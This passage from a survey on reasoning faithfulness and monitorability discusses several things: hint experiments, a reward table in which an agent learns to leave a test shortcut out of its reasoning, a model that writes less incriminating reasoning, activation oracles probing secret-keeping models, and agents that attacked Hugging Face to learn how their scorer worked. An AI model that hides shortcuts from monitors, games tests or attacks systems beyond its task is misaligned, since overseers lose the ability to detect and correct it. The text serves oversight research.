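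The gap matters to users, who often see only the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, notes that publishing a model's full reasoning may create privacy, safety or manipulation risks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) treats exact reasoning traces as something to protect from people who want to copy a model's abilities. A developer can therefore have a fairly informative explanation of a decision while the customer has a poor one.

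Hint experiments test only influences that a researcher thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions. It might say yes to both "Is the upper corridor longer than the lower one?" and "Is the lower corridor longer than the upper one?", with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often than others but were still not entirely faithful.

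According to Young's summary, Lanham and colleagues tested the reasoning in Claude models more directly by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and rephrasing it. If a mistake in a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model was probably not relying on that step. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks, so a test on maths problems is weak evidence of whether the same model relies on its reasoning when it books a flight.

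In defence of the chain of thought, these failures are mostly omissions. Reasoning that leaves out a user's remark may still include the calculation that ruled out two of the other answers. Baker and colleagues argue that imperfect reasoning can remain highly informative if it correlates with the behaviour people care about. That is a weaker standard than faithfulness, and it is more useful to a supervisor who wants to know whether an agent is cheating than to a user who wants to know why it gave a particular answer.

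### Why rewarding the reasoning can make it less informative

A developer could try to improve the reasoning by rewarding it directly, using a process reward model that scores each step instead of only the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that models can learn to write steps that look mathematically serious without doing the necessary calculation, or to write longer text because longer text tends to score higher.

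Penalties can also backfire. Suppose a programming agent solves a task properly 40% of the time, but can pass the tests with a shortcut 90% of the time. The developer adds a grader that reads the agent's reasoning and subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The table shows the agent's expected reward.

| What the agent does | Reward for the result only | With a penalty on the reasoning |
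|---|---|---|
| Solves the task properly | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the penalty, the agent earns more reward by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning than by mentioning it, but the proper solution is still not the best choice. Without the penalty, the agent would still learn to take the shortcut, but it would have no reason to leave it out of its reasoning, so a developer might read about it and repair the tests.

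In September 2026, OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping reasoning and grading apart. Its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover the records and safeguards a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach models to evade people who monitor that reasoning. The guidelines still recommend that graders penalise models for exploiting their test environments.

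Reasoning can become uninformative even when it isn't graded. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares rewards based on the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer after writing its reasoning. None of these rewards scores the reasoning itself. When the reward was the logarithm of that probability and a program could not check the answers, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and never grew back. On problems with checkable answers, it shrank at first but later recovered. The researchers have no complete explanation, but shorter reasoning was correlated with higher reward early in training, which would have pushed the model to write less.

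### The reduced monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures monitorability, which differs slightly from faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor, either a person or another model, can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. In a later example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that does not.

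OpenAI's earlier results were fairly reassuring. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions also made it easier to monitor.

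By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most lengths of output, so shorter reasoning cannot be the whole cause.

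OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. These qualifications don't make Astra's reasoning a better explanation of its behavior. A well-behaved agent with uninformative reasoning may be safer to use than its predecessor and still be harder to understand. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine a model beyond its chain of thought.

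The loss may not be limited to one model. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile". Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so the network can do more computation between written words. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow its precedent and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

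### Models that summarise or read another model

A capable agent can work for hours and leave a transcript that nobody has time to read. Another language model could read it all and tell a person what happened. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI already has models that review full transcripts and decide whether a person should look. The test it describes measured how soon the system raised an alert, not how often its account of an agent's reasons was true. That accuracy needs to be measured too, because GPT-4's descriptions of the search-and-rescue agents were often plausible but wrong.

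An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations, the lists of numbers that model's layers produce as it processes text, and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It therefore does not depend on what the agent writes. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to examine. The examined model does not change, so the oracle is an outside assistant, but its user needs access to the model's internals.

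To ask a question, the researchers record an activation **v** for each token of interest and put the same number of placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. At each placeholder, they add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activation **h**:

**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula rescales **v** to the length of **h** before adding it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example where **h** is (3, 4) and **v** is (0, 10), the rescaled **v** is (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). Rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or even the difference between two models' activations, without separate adjustments.

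The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a model was given (such as what tone to use), some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle has to give the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. The table compares the oracles with the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

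| What the model keeps secret | Activation oracle | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| An encoded extra instruction in its prompt | 59% | 52% |
| A word it hints at but never says | 21% | 4% |

The oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used procedures designed for each task, but it missed the secret word about four times in five. Methods that don't use the model's internals were also competitive, and the oracles matched or beat them on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks. The best of these methods had the model complete a message that began "The secret is...".

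In a further test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It often identified the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was harmless. It did about as well as earlier methods. A developer could use this to look for effects of training that nobody recorded at the time. But a secret word or a topic is much simpler than a reason, and these tests do not show whether an oracle could correctly explain why an agent preferred one action to another.

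A reader also cannot tell from the oracle's answer whether it is a bad one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an answer is a plain sentence with no sign of certainty, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Asking for a confidence rating does not solve this, because the written ratings barely indicate whether the answer is correct. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention stairs is therefore weak evidence that the robot's network ignores them. An oracle may also mention information that is present in the network but does not affect what the agent does, as with the decoders that Roy and colleagues criticise.

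### Outsiders explaining an agent from its records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to explain why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

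In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Other agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks. The agents' reasoning suggested these aims, whereas someone who saw only the attack might have assumed that they wanted Hugging Face's data. A policy graph could have counted how often the agents took each step, but it could have shown their interest in the scorer only if its designer had thought of that aim beforehand.

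The hint experiments show that models often leave influences out, so we should be cautious about drawing conclusions from what a transcript does not contain. They give less reason to doubt a motive that an agent states openly and then acts on. The explanation for the attack is therefore better supported than the investigators' finding that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since that finding depends partly on what the agents did not write. However, the agents were exchanging messages, so we cannot treat each one that mentioned the scorer as independent confirmation.

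The investigation was limited to about a week of activity and, by agreement with OpenAI, to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI did not pay for it, but decided what data to provide. Such an investigation also depends on accurate records, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

Transcripts from a single week cannot show how the agents came to focus on the scorer. As in the blackjack problem, explaining that requires examining what the agents learned from. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

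In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors, including METR, access to training data and to copies of models saved at different stages of training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

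### What carries over from games and robots

The warnings about faithfulness carry over best to language-model agents. Changing a language model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes is the same kind of test as correcting a robot's concepts, and both show that readable content may or may not guide the decision. Atrey and colleagues' advice about saliency maps also applies. A sentence in a chain of thought can be treated as a hypothesis about the agent, which an experimenter can often test by removing the supposed cause and running the agent again.

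The methods carry over less easily to language-model agents. HIGHLIGHTS uses Q-values to rank decisions, and a model trained with GRPO has none. Token probabilities are a poor substitute, because "big" and "large" can be almost equally likely when the choice between them doesn't matter. The same problem arises with "left" and "up-left" in Pac-Man, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens instead of nine moves. Many language-model agents receive a single reward at the end and have no critic, so reward decomposition would have nothing to split. A belief map would need an entry for every possible text.

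Influence predictors and policy graphs look more adaptable. A designer could write predicates such as "the tests have failed" or "the agent is editing a file", then count how often each action follows. But these methods have been tested on games and simulated control tasks, not on language-model agents.

It is also unclear whether people who read an agent's reasoning can predict its next action or find its faults better than people who only watch it work. Young counts how often models acknowledge a hint, Karvonen and colleagues count correct answers about secrets, and OpenAI measures what a monitor can predict, but none of these figures measures how well human readers do. The Ms. Pacman players were confident in easy sentences, and Zhang and colleagues' participants failed to spot false statements, which suggests that fluent reasoning could make readers feel better informed than they are.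 Researchers could test whether the reasoning helps by showing two groups the same record of an agent's actions, giving the reasoning to only one group, and comparing their predictions.
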